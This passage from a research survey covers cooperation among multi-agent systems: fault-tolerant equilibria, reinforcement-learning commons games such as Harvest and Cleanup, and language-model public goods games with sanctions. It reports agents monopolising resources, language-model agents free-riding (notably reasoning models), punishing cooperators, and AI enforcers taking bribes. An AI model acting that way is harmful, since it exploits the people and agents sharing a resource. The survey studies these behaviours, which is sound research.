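Halpern gives the example of a group of agents at a bargaining table. If all of them stay, each gets 2. If any leave, the leavers get 1 and those who stay get 0. Nobody gains by leaving, alone or with others, so staying is an equilibrium that no coalition has reason to break. But if even one agent leaves by mistake, everyone who stays gets 0.

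*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) separates two properties. A set of strategies is *resilient* to coalitions of a given size if no such coalition can deviate in a way that benefits any of its members. It is *immune* to a given number of faulty agents if nothing they do leaves any other agent worse off. A robust equilibrium has both properties and also gives agents no reason to deviate when faulty agents are present. In the bargaining game, staying is resilient to coalitions of any size but not immune to even one faulty agent.

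Immunity is a demanding standard that full contribution in a one-round public goods game never meets, because each missing unit reduces every other member's payoff by *k*/*n*. The loss may be small, though. *Fault tolerance in large games* shows that some large games have a built-in tolerance for irrational players. In the 256-member public goods game mentioned earlier, one faulty agent reduces each other member's payoff by less than a hundredth of a point per round. But having many members does not protect a commons if one of them can take most of the stock.

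Eliaz studies group decisions in which up to *f* members may behave in any way. They may make mistakes, try to sabotage the decision, or pursue a goal that the available options don't capture, like voters who stay home to punish their own side. The other members know one another's preferences, but neither they nor the planner knows which members are faulty.

In Eliaz's mechanism, every member announces everyone's preferences, a proposed outcome and a number. If at least *n* − *f* members agree on an outcome that fits the preferences they announce, the planner carries it out. If one fewer agree, the remaining *f* + 1 members can overturn the result, but only by jointly proposing an alternative that none of them likes better according to the majority's account of their preferences. At least one of these dissenters must be sound and would gain nothing by objecting if the majority were telling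 the truth, so the objection is evidence that the majority is wrong. If disagreement is wider, the member that named the highest number chooses the outcome. Any member could win this contest by naming a higher number, so it has no stable result unless the members already agree on what they want.

The mechanism works for decisions that meet two technical conditions, as long as there are at least three members and the number of faulty members, *f*, is less than *n*/2 − 1, where *n* is the total number of members. Up to 3 members in 10 can therefore be faulty, or 48 in 100. This limit is high, but it applies only where the planner controls the outcome and faulty members can do no more than send misleading announcements. The mechanism would suit a system that allocates server capacity, but not a public goods game, in which a faulty agent can keep its unit instead of contributing it.

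The backup protocol of Aiyer and colleagues, with its lower limit of (*n* − 2)/3, has to rely on its members to discipline each other. A machine refuses service to another that fails to send an expected message and imposes extra work on one that answers late, so nobody has to judge who was at fault. The protocol's tolerance of rational machines depends on a trusted authority controlling who joins, on each member having one identity and gaining from taking part, and on rational machines not colluding. Aiyer and colleagues count colluding machines as Byzantine, so 40 selfish machines colluding in a group of 100 would exceed the limit of 32, even if none of them aimed to harm the system.

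Abraham and colleagues do allow for collusion in their work on secret sharing. Each of *n* agents holds a piece of a secret, and any *m* pieces together reveal it. A selfish agent would like to receive the others' pieces without sending its own. To prevent this, the protocol runs in rounds, many of them dummies that contain no secret, and an agent can't tell whether a round is real until it has enough pieces. If anyone withholds a piece, the exchange stops for good. Suppose an agent values learning the secret along with everyone else at 2, learning it alone at 5 and never learning it at 0. If 30% of rounds are real, withholding brings the agent 1.5 on average, which is less than the 2 it gets if everyone sends their pieces.

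Suppose a secret is split into pieces among ten agents. If all ten pieces are needed to recover it, the scheme withstands a coalition of nine, but one faulty agent can keep the secret from everybody. To withstand two faulty agents, the rule can require at most eight pieces. Because the faulty agents might also give their pieces to a coalition, the scheme then withstands coalitions of at most five. These figures assume standard cryptography.

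A central auctioneer or mediator would make many such problems easier, but a group may not have one that everybody trusts. *A System for Distributed Mechanisms* (2007) has every participant's program compute the decision and the payments, so the process can finish even if some programs crash after sending their bids. Lying is harder to deal with than crashing. In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) work out when agents can replace a trusted mediator by exchanging messages. Suppose there are *n* agents, the largest coalition has *r* members, and *t* agents are faulty. If the agents have only private channels and don't know each other's payoffs, *n* must be greater than 3*r* + 3*t*. If they also have cryptography and a trusted registry of public keys, *n* need only be greater than *r* + *t*, although an agent may still be able to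 gain a very small amount by deviating.

| Approach | Faulty agents tolerated | Example with 100 agents | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliaz's decision mechanism | Fewer than *n*/2 − 1 | 48 | Sound members know each other's preferences; a planner carries out the decision |
| Backup protocol of Aiyer and colleagues | At most (*n* − 2)/3 | 32, and all others may be selfish | Controlled entry, one identity each, no collusion among rational members |
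| Replacing a mediator, without cryptography | Fewer than *n*/3 − *r* | 23, with coalitions of up to 10 | Private channels; a robust equilibrium exists with the mediator |
| Replacing a mediator, with cryptography and a key registry | Fewer than *n* − *r* | 89, with coalitions of up to 10 | As above, plus limited computing power and a trusted registry |

In the last two rows, the 11 non-faulty agents out of 100 can still do whatever a mediator would have done for them, but no mediator can force the 89 faulty agents to contribute to a public good.

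Even these guarantees may be out of reach when sending a message lowers the sender's utility. *Regret-freedom isn't free*, by Wong, Levy and colleagues, proves that no useful robust equilibrium exists in this case if the sender also can't prove it sent the message and any recipient might be faulty. A robust equilibrium requires each agent's strategy to be best whatever the faulty agents do, but a sender would have done better to send nothing to a recipient that had crashed before the game began. Wong and colleagues compare the requirement to demanding that car insurance be the right purchase whether or not anyone steals the car. They propose instead that agents do what is best given the faults they expect, or guard against the worst case, and show that useful equilibria then exist. This seems a more realistic aim for AI agents, since every message they send uses computation, but the guarantee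 then depends on how well the agents estimate the risk.

### What written rules leave out

All these results assume that someone can list the relevant situations in advance. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties must do in every possible situation. This may happen because the parties didn't foresee a situation or because they can't prove to an outsider that it has occurred.

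A rule at the lake that allows each of five agents 10 fish a month is incomplete in this sense. It works while the stock is 100. If disease cuts the stock to 60, the agents can still take 50 fish, the remaining 10 double to 20, and the lake is empty the month after. Neither punishment nor a gate that enforces the cap would prevent this, because no agent exceeds the cap. Allowing each agent a tenth of the current stock would hold it steady at 60. But if a sixth agent joined under that rule, the stock would shrink by a fifth every month.

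One remedy is to write more conditions into the rule. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let language-model agents do this in a version of the GovSim fishery by writing laws as short programs, previewing their effects and voting on them. Rehm replayed the vote on one law, which included a clause that would remove a member in a crisis, with eight models. The share of votes in favour was 8% when the preview showed that a named member would be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal would happen in a later round, so the preview showed no effects.

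The difference remained even when voters saw the full program and most of them described the removal in their own words, so ignorance of the clause doesn't seem to explain it. Agents may therefore accept terms in advance that they would reject once it was clear who would lose out. In Rehm's simulation, the program carries out an approved law automatically. If the agents had to carry it out themselves, they could still refuse when the crisis came.

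## What have reinforcement-learning agents shown about cooperation with strangers?

Learning agents that share a resource well among themselves often lose most of the benefit when a few selfish strangers join them. Game theory usually assumes that agents can carry out the strategy they choose, but reinforcement-learning agents have to learn by trial and error how to move, harvest and punish, adjusting their behaviour to earn more points. Since 2017, researchers, many of them at Google's DeepMind laboratory, have used such agents to study when groups stop overharvesting.

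### Cooperation as a course of behaviour

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is a single move. In a fishery it is a pattern of many small acts, none of which is cooperative by itself. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, defined a kind of game that captures this. They began with the four payoffs of a two-player dilemma: *R* for each player when both cooperate, *P* for each when both defect, *T* for defecting against a cooperator, and *S* for cooperating with a defector. The game is a social dilemma if

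*R* > *P*, *R* > *S*, 2*R* > *T* + *S*, and either *T* > *R* or *P* > *S*.

The third condition means that taking turns exploiting each other is worse than cooperating. The last gives two possible reasons to defect: greed (*T* > *R*) and fear of being exploited (*P* > *S*). The prisoner's dilemma used earlier, with payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, meets every condition and gives agents both reasons to defect.

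For games with many steps, Leibo and colleagues replaced the two moves with two sets of policies. A policy is a rule that links what an agent sees to what it does. They sorted policies by a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and left out those in the middle. Playing policies from the two sets against each other gives four average long-run payoffs. If these payoffs satisfy the conditions above from at least one starting state, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

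In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other after two hits. Firing earns no points. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples regrew slowly and where removal lasted longer. Agents with the power to suspend others can therefore learn to use it against rivals, and longer suspensions give them more reason to do so.

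Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the definition of a social dilemma to larger groups. Each agent must do better when all cooperate than when all defect or when it cooperates alone. An agent must also earn more reward by defecting than by cooperating, either when most of the others cooperate (greed) or when few do (fear).

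### Harvest and Cleanup

Two games of this kind became standard tests. One, Harvest, is a commons in which agents walk around a map, seeing only the area near them, and earn a point for each apple they pick. In the version Hughes and colleagues used, an empty spot has a 5% chance of regrowing its apple at each step if at least three other apples remain within two squares. The chance falls to 2% with two apples nearby, 0.5% with one and zero with none. A picked apple therefore takes about 20 steps to return in a full patch and 200 in a nearly empty one, and a bare patch stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps. An agent that spares the last apple in a patch may lose it to another agent.

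Cleanup is a public goods game. Apples grow in a field, but waste builds up in a river and slows their growth. The game starts with so much waste that no apples grow. An agent has to leave the field to remove waste and earns nothing for removing it, while any agent can collect the apples that result.

Selfish learners do badly in both games. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, followed a group of them through thousands of rounds of an early version of Harvest. At first the agents wandered at random, and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 rounds, they were skilled enough to strip the map halfway through each round. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted randomly. An agent gains by learning to harvest faster, but because all of them were learning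 at once, they depleted the apples they shared.

The group then recovered without any agent having to care about the others. Agents in this version could fire a beam that removed its target for 25 steps, with no direct effect on anyone's points. When apples grew scarce, agents learned to remove their competitors. The apples then lasted because fewer agents were harvesting at any moment, not because greed had become less rewarding. Total harvests eventually rose slightly above their original level. Without the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the round ended.

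Perolat and colleagues also gave the beam to only one agent in a group of twelve. That agent took over a small territory and kept the others out. It harvested there sustainably because nobody else could take the apples it spared, while the other eleven agents depleted most of the map. When every agent had a beam and the map had rooms with one entrance each, the first agent to learn to guard a room could take much of the harvest for a long time. On a map with one especially rich room, the others never caught up.

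When exclusion was left to the agents, they also excluded each other too much. Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for all of them to use it. The group's total harvest would have been highest if seven agents had not used it.

### Agents that dislike unequal rewards

Hughes and colleagues tried changing what the agents wanted. They used a model from behavioural economics in which an agent's utility is

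its own reward − α × (how far others are ahead of it, on average) − β × (how far it is ahead of others, on average).

Each average covers all the other agents and counts a gap in the opposite direction as zero. The α term works like envy and the β term like guilt. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

With these numbers, suppose one agent at the lake takes 30 fish and the other four take 10 each. If the agent that takes 30 feels guilt, its utility is 29, so guilt alone barely discourages overfishing in a single month. An envious agent with 10 fish has a utility of 10 − 5 × 5 = −15. If it can give up 1 fish to impose a fine of 50 on the overfisher, its utility rises to about 5, even though it now has fewer fish. An envious agent therefore has a reason to carry out punishment that a selfish one would leave to others. In the actual games, agents compare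 running totals of recent rewards, so an agent feels guilt or envy again at every step until the gap fades.

Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned the river and the group's harvest rose. Cleaning grows more apples for the others, so it directly reduces the cleaner's guilt. Envy did not help, since fining an agent for harvesting doesn't teach it to clean.

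In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, far less than envy. A single envious agent among five was enough to make harvesting sustainable, because the other four learned to avoid its fines. But the fines consumed a large share of the points the group earned, as often happens when people punish each other in laboratory games. Each fine also took 50 times as many points from its target as from the punisher, so enforcement required an unusually small sacrifice.

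One enforcer could discipline four selfish agents, but guilt worked only when most of the group had it. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable". The enforcer's fines, like any others, would not have restrained an agent that didn't care about points.

The penalty representing guilt or envy also had to be immediate. When Hughes and colleagues delayed it, its benefit disappeared. Selfish learners overharvest partly because they fail to connect picking an apple now with a bare patch much later, and an immediate penalty works without their having to learn that connection. This supports the earlier suggestion that a fine should come soon after the overuse.

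### Learning what to punish

An envious agent punishes whoever is ahead, whether or not they broke a rule. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied agents that had to learn to enforce a stated rule. The agents ate berries of many colours for 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, but its only effect came 100 steps later, when every further berry became worth 1 point instead of 4. The agents struggled to learn which colour had caused the drop.

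Köster and colleagues compared three versions of the game. The first had no rule. The second made the poisonous berry taboo, and an agent that ate it appeared in a different colour to the others. If another agent punished it, the offender lost 35 points and the punisher gained a net 15, but an agent that punished an innocent one lost 20. The third version added a taboo on a harmless berry, with the same penalties.

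The taboo on poison helped because agents could learn to avoid it from prompt punishment, which they had failed to do from delayed illness. More surprisingly, adding the pointless taboo made agents learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and improved results in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues suggest that the extra rule gave agents more chances to practise enforcement.

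These agents did not have to solve two of the hardest problems of enforcement. The game identified every offender correctly, and it rewarded agents for punishing, so none had a reason to leave punishment to others. Each punishment still reduced the group's total score by 20 points. The experiment shows that extra practice can help agents learn to enforce a rule, but not that they would enforce it if punishing lowered their own scores.

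In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave their agents no ready-made rule. The agents could see every punishment in the group but not each other's rewards or policies. Each agent learned from these punishments to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and had a built-in motive to punish in line with the group. Shared norms emerged, and under some conditions they helped the group cooperate.

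Agents from competing companies are unlikely to share their code or goals, so a public record of sanctions is a practical basis for cooperation among them. But an agent that copies the group's punishments can also help spread a useless or harmful norm. For example, a coalition that punished cooperators might be able to teach newcomers to punish them too.

### How Melting Pot tests agents with strangers

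The agents in these studies mostly met others that had trained alongside them. They could do well by fitting one another's habits, but might still do badly with strangers. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests to measure cooperation with unfamiliar agents.

Each test, called a *scenario*, combines a *substrate* (the map and rules of a game) with a *background population* of agents that the developer has never seen. Developers may train their own agents, the *focal population*, on the substrate for as long as they like. The focal agents then enter the scenario without further training, and their score is the average number of points they earn, excluding the background agents' points.

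Focal agents are *residents* when they outnumber the background agents and *visitors* when they are outnumbered. Residents have to sustain their own cooperation despite a few strangers, while visitors have to recognise and fit in with the majority's habits. A self-driving car company might face either situation, depending on how many of its cars are on the road. Another test fills every place with copies of one agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved the same way.

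Leibo and colleagues compared selfish agents, which earned only their own points, with prosocial agents, which shared all points equally during training. They trained both kinds with each of three learning algorithms. The table gives the average points per focal agent, with ranges covering the three algorithms.

| Game | Company | Selfishly trained | Prosocially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Harvest, 16 agents | Own group only | 16.1–16.3 | 51.2–65.7 |
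| | 2 uncooperative strangers | 16.1–16.2 | 16.4–24.5 |
| | 6 uncooperative strangers | 15.9–16.7 | 5.5–13.4 |
| Cleanup, 7 agents | Own group only | 0.0 | 36.9–188.6 |
| | 3 free-riding strangers | 0.0 | 3.5–28.4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 8 agents | Own group only | 7.1–7.3 | 18.6–22.8 |
| | 2 defecting strangers | 7.0–7.4 | 6.2–6.6 |

Prosocial agents did far better among themselves. In open Harvest, agents that moved at random got 30 points, and selfish agents earned about half that. The recovery that Perolat and colleagues observed did not occur here, even though the agents had a beam, perhaps because apples regrew several times more slowly.

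In a group of sixteen, two uncooperative strangers reduced the prosocial agents' harvest by about two-thirds, though the prosocial agents still did at least as well as selfish agents would have. With six such strangers, they did worse than selfish agents. Prosocial training changed from an advantage to a handicap when uncooperative strangers made up somewhere between 12% and 38% of the group. Leibo and colleagues attribute this kind of weakness to training in which everyone cooperates, so agents never learn to deal with a defector.

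Exploitation accounts for only part of the losses. The strangers in Harvest also fired their beams often, which would have reduced the residents' harvest even if apples had been unlimited. In the prisoner's dilemma, prosocial agents' scores fell to between 11.9 and 13.8 even when the two strangers always cooperated, so some of the loss came simply from playing with unfamiliar partners.

In Cleanup, by contrast, prosocial agents remained better off than selfish ones even when three of the seven agents never cleaned. Selfish residents left the river dirty, so they had no apples and earned nothing. Prosocial agents earned less when others exploited them, but they still had some apples.

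In Cleanup, groups could also do badly without any defectors. The best prosocial group earned 188.6 points per agent in training but only 13.5 when copies of one agent filled every place. This was probably because its members had divided the work, with some cleaning and others harvesting, and identical copies could not reproduce that division.

### Walls instead of kindness

Another version of Harvest places the apples in rooms that one agent can defend. The ranking reversed in this version, with selfish agents earning between 50.6 and 99.4 points and prosocial agents earning between 16.8 and 27.6. When six of the sixteen agents were strangers, the best selfish group still averaged 91.4 points.

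The strangers in this test were less destructive than those in open Harvest, since they often harvested sustainably once they had a room. Even so, the result suggests that limiting access can do a lot to prevent overharvesting. The walls divided a shared resource into private ones, so each agent suffered the consequences of its own overharvesting. But walls, like a cap on catches, cannot make agents do shared work such as cleaning the river, and they exclude any agent that fails to get a room.

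### Can training with mixed company help?

If agents are vulnerable because they have trained only with similar agents, training them with varied partners may help. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) tested this by giving agents different social value orientations, which measure how much an agent weighs others' gains against its own. In two social dilemmas, agents from these mixed populations learned more general and better-performing behaviour than agents from uniform populations.

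Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, found a limit to this approach. They expressed each agent's orientation as an angle θ, and trained it to maximise

own reward × cos θ + others' average reward × sin θ.

An agent with an angle of 0° values only its own reward, while one at 45° values its own and others' rewards equally. The researchers used four agents, with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. The −15° agent is mildly competitive, so it loses a little when others gain. They then trained a new agent to maximize its own reward against these four, and tested it with strangers.

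The new agent's results depended on the game. In a stag hunt, where cooperating brings the highest reward if the partner also cooperates and defecting is the safe choice, it learned to cooperate mostly with cooperators. It scored 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.86 for a comparison agent trained against selfish partners. In chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome, the new agent also learned to adapt to its partner but scored 0.70, below the comparison agent's 0.75.

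In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent trained with varied partners learned to defect against everyone. Its training partners had learned either to cooperate or to defect regardless of what it did, and defecting is the best reply to both. It then did poorly in tests with partners that returned cooperation for cooperation. Variety in training partners is therefore not enough for this kind of dilemma. Agents also need partners that respond to what they do, or an institution, such as a sanction or a contract, that makes defecting less rewarding.

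### From game worlds to language models

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the tests to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios and allowed agents to have different roles. A public contest followed in 2023, and several entries outperformed the standard algorithms. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used Melting Pot and two other test suites to study a single agent that joins unfamiliar teammates and opponents. The agent retrieves records of how others have behaved and uses them to adjust its policy, and it outperformed earlier methods.

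An agent can score well on such tests without cooperating. When three focal agents join four altruists in Cleanup, the intended solution is for the focal agents to eat apples and let the altruists clean. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish visitor among seven unconditional cooperators earned 21 to 31 points, while a prosocial visitor earned about 6. An agent that gets better at reading strangers may also get better at exploiting them, so a designer also needs to measure how the other agents fare.

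*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith et al., 2025) applied the same idea to language models. Concordia is a simulator in which agents state their actions in words and a language model determines what happens next. In a 2024 contest, entrants' agents met unfamiliar partners in situations ranging from negotiation to collective action. The agents fell well short of reliable cooperation, especially where they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Current models are much more capable, so these results may understate what agents can now do.

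The findings about payoffs probably carry over best to language models, because they depend more on the game than on how an agent learns. A cooperator that never adjusts to defectors will lose out to them whether it is a small neural network or a language model, and a locked room will keep out either kind of agent. Dividing work among identical copies may also be a problem for language models, since many users run the same one, but copies that can talk can easily assign roles.

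Findings about how agents learn are harder to transfer to language models. The Melting Pot agents each trained for a billion steps, and the selfish agents in Harvest changed their behaviour only after many fines. A language model typically does not retrain itself while it works, so a fine can influence it only if it learns of the fine and takes it into account. However, a designer can tell a language model which berry is poisonous. The model also doesn't need to practise aiming a beam, so the main benefit that Köster and colleagues propose for pointless rules may not apply to it.

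Unlike reinforcement-learning agents, language models also start with habits from their training text and instructions from their users. A model trained on text about fair shares, for instance, may restrain itself before anyone punishes it.

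## Do sanctions discipline agents that would otherwise free-ride?

Sanctions often discipline people in laboratory games, but the evidence that they discipline language-model agents is much weaker. The most cooperative models seldom punish anyone, and some groups of agents contribute less once they can punish each other.

### When a fine deters

An agent that weighs gains and losses has a reason not to free-ride if

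*p* × *F* > *g*,

where *p* is the chance that the group catches and punishes it, *F* is the penalty and *g* is what it gains by free-riding. This is the calculation behind the earlier example at the lake, where a fine of 30 fish deterred an agent from taking 20 extra only if the chance of detection was above two-thirds.

The formula assumes that the group never fines a cooperator. If it fines cooperators with probability *q*, cooperating no longer avoids the whole penalty, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *F* > *g*. If the group fines 80% of overfishers, the expected fine is 24 fish, which is enough to deter them. But if it also fines 20% of the agents that took only their 10 fish, overfishing raises an agent's expected fine by just 18 fish, which is less than the agent gains by overfishing. A fine of 40 would deter overfishing again, but cooperators would then lose an average of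 8 of their 10 fish a month.

### Who pays for punishment?

Punishing someone usually requires the punisher to give something up too. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a public goods game played by seven language-model agents. In each of 15 rounds, an agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to a pot, which is multiplied by 1.6. Each agent also has a second set of 20 tokens, which it can spend on punishing or rewarding other members if its group allows sanctions. A token spent on punishment takes 3 tokens from its target, and a token spent on reward gives its target 1. The agent keeps whatever it doesn't spend.

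Suppose all seven agents are in such a group. A contributor gets back about 0.23 of each token it puts in, so an agent gains 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. If each of the other six agents spends one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18 tokens, which is more than it gained. If only five do, the fine drops to 15 and free-riding is profitable again.

One agent could instead pay all 6 tokens itself. If the free-rider then starts contributing 20 tokens, every other member earns 4.6 tokens more per round. The punisher recovers its 6 tokens in the second round of compliance, but the five agents that paid nothing get the same increase and are ahead from the first round. Each agent would therefore prefer that another agent punish. An agent that cooperates but leaves punishment to others is a second-order free-rider, and if every agent does this, nobody punishes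 the original free-rider. In the last round, a self-interested agent has no reason to punish.

The group could also punish members that fail to punish free-riders, but this has a cost too, so members again have a reason to leave it to others. Alternatively, the group could appoint an enforcer with its own budget for fines. It would then depend on that enforcer, which may take bribes or punish too much, as some of the AI leaders tested in *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) did.

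Some models punish even when they have no clear prospect of gaining from it. In one test in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), a model learned that one stranger had taken points from another. It could give up 6 of its own 100 points to remove 30 from the offender, without knowing whether it would ever deal with either of them again. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials. When a partner had failed to return its own generosity, however, GPT-4o punished that partner in only 13 of 100 trials. A model's willingness to enforce a norm in one setting therefore doesn't reliably predict what it will do in another.

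### What sanctions do among people

In 1992, Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner found that people sharing a laboratory commons would pay to fine each other, but the fees and fines used up the benefit unless the participants could also talk. In 2000, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed that punishment by fellow players could sustain contributions in a public goods game. In the human data that *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses for comparison, the average contribution in the final round was 3.0 tokens out of 20 without punishment and 15.2 with it.

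People will even choose to live under sanctions. In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let players decide each round whether to join a group with sanctions or one without. Many chose the group without sanctions at first, but about 93% were choosing the one with sanctions by the end.

Punishment can also fall on cooperators. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter found that players in some societies often punished those who contributed the most. One explanation is that free-riders were taking revenge on the cooperators who had punished them. Punishing cooperators raises *q* in the formula above, so punishment loses its power to discipline even if the group catches most free-riders.

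### Models that reward more than they punish

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted the 2006 experiment for language models. Each round, the agents chose between a group with sanctions and one without, each with its own pot. They could see what everyone had done in the previous five rounds, but their labels changed every round, so none of them could build a reputation or pursue a grudge. They could not talk to each other. The prompts explained the rules without telling agents to maximise their own earnings or to help the group.

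All seven agents in a run were copies of one model. Most models played five runs, but o1-preview and o3-mini on its high reasoning setting played only one each because of the cost. The table also includes the people in the 2006 experiment.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 or less | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
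| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 | Close to 0% by the end | – |
| **Without built-in reasoning** | | | | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| **Reasoning models** | | | | | |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
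| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% | 39.8 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the groups into four patterns of behaviour. The four models without built-in reasoning became more cooperative over time. Groups of o1-mini abandoned the sanctioning group and eventually contributed nothing. Groups of o3-mini on its low and medium settings kept contributing roughly the same amount, often about half their tokens, whatever happened. Groups of o1-preview and of o3-mini on its high setting swung between cooperating and defecting.

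Joining the sanctioning group was not enough to produce high contributions. On its medium setting, o3-mini joined every time but contributed only 11 tokens on average, while GPT-4o-mini joined much less often and contributed 15.

People used about five punishments for every three rewards, but every model rewarded more often than it punished. Rewards have an advantage here because they move a token from one agent to another, while each punishment destroys 4 tokens (1 from the punisher and 3 from the target). Without punishment, each agent earns 40 tokens a round if nobody contributes and 52 if everyone contributes fully. GPT-4o-mini's agents contributed enough to earn about 49 tokens each, but they earned 41.4. The agents in the single run of o3-mini on high earned 37.0, less than if none of them had contributed or punished. Punishment probably explains both shortfalls.

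But a threat of punishment uses no resources when it works, because nobody has to carry it out. Rewards have to continue for as long as the group wants contributions. They also allow second-order free-riding, in which agents collect rewards without giving any.

The experiment doesn't show that sanctions caused the cooperation, because every run offered a sanctioning group. One test suggests that Llama would have cooperated anyway. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cut the effect of a punishment token from 3 tokens to 1, so that deterring a free-rider would take 16 punishment tokens instead of 6. Llama's average contribution stayed at about 19, and o1-mini's rose slightly, from 5.4 to 6.1. Each result comes from only one run, but neither points to a strong deterrent effect.

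### Groups that contribute less when they can punish

A better test is to run the same game with and without punishment. Teo did this with six sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5, in groups of four. Adding punishment lowered the average final contribution at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. In humans, it raised the average by about 12 tokens.

One likely reason is that the agents often punished the wrong members. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Revenge does not explain this, because agents punished in one round were no more likely to punish others in the next. At two of those sizes, the pattern was already there in the first round. Only the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, clearly punished low contributors more. Teo tried calling the sanction a "punishment", a "deduction", a "fee" or "points", and no word consistently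 produced higher contributions.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports a similar result for a wider range of open-weight models. The option to punish reduced final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by more than half of the tokens available. The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest drops, but this doesn't prove that punishing caused them, since falling contributions can also provoke punishment. Two models never punished, and their contributions did not change.

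Most of these models are small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the results may not apply to the best current models, which might target free-riders more accurately. Before adding peer punishment to a group of agents, a designer should still check whom those agents punish.

Sanctions also cannot discipline agents that are unable to change their behaviour. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market of 18 traders run by DeepSeek-V3, each of which could spend 1 point to fine another trader 3. Over 200 rounds, they added 16 programs that always cheated, whether or not they were fined. The original traders earned an average of 685 points each, compared with 1,209 in a market where they could talk but not punish. Ng and Shen blame second-order free-riding, in which traders leave punishment to others.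 However, traders that merely declined to punish should have done about as well as those that had no way to punish. The traders with sanctions were also far behind in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived, with 189 points against 318. This suggests that the sanctions themselves did damage, though Ng and Shen ran each market only once.

### Does reasoning make models free-ride?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation and may impair it. The agents' written explanations fit this view. In groups that became more cooperative, agents cited cooperation in 92% of their explanations for contributions, compared with 28% in the o1-mini groups. The o1-mini agents cited free-riding in 28% of their explanations, while agents in the cooperative groups almost never did.

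Li and Shirado provide more direct evidence. They gave models a one-off public goods game with four players, in which a contributor gets back half of what it puts in. They compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models from the same companies, running each model 100 times.

| Company | Contributions without reasoning | Contributions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96 (GPT-4o) | 20 (o1) |
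| Google | 100 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 2 (Flash Thinking) |
| DeepSeek | 23 (V3) | 0 (R1) |
| Anthropic | 99 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 93 (with extended thinking) |

The models in these pairs may differ in more than reasoning, but Li and Shirado also varied reasoning within a single model. Asking GPT-4o to reason in five or six steps before deciding cut its contribution rate by about 60%. Still, Claude continued to contribute with extended thinking, and DeepSeek-V3 usually kept its points without it, so reasoning is neither sufficient nor necessary for free-riding.

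The effect spread in mixed groups. When Li and Shirado grouped two GPT-4o agents with two o1 agents for ten rounds without sanctions, o1 gradually contributed more and GPT-4o less. The group's contribution rate fell from 57.5% to below 50%. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

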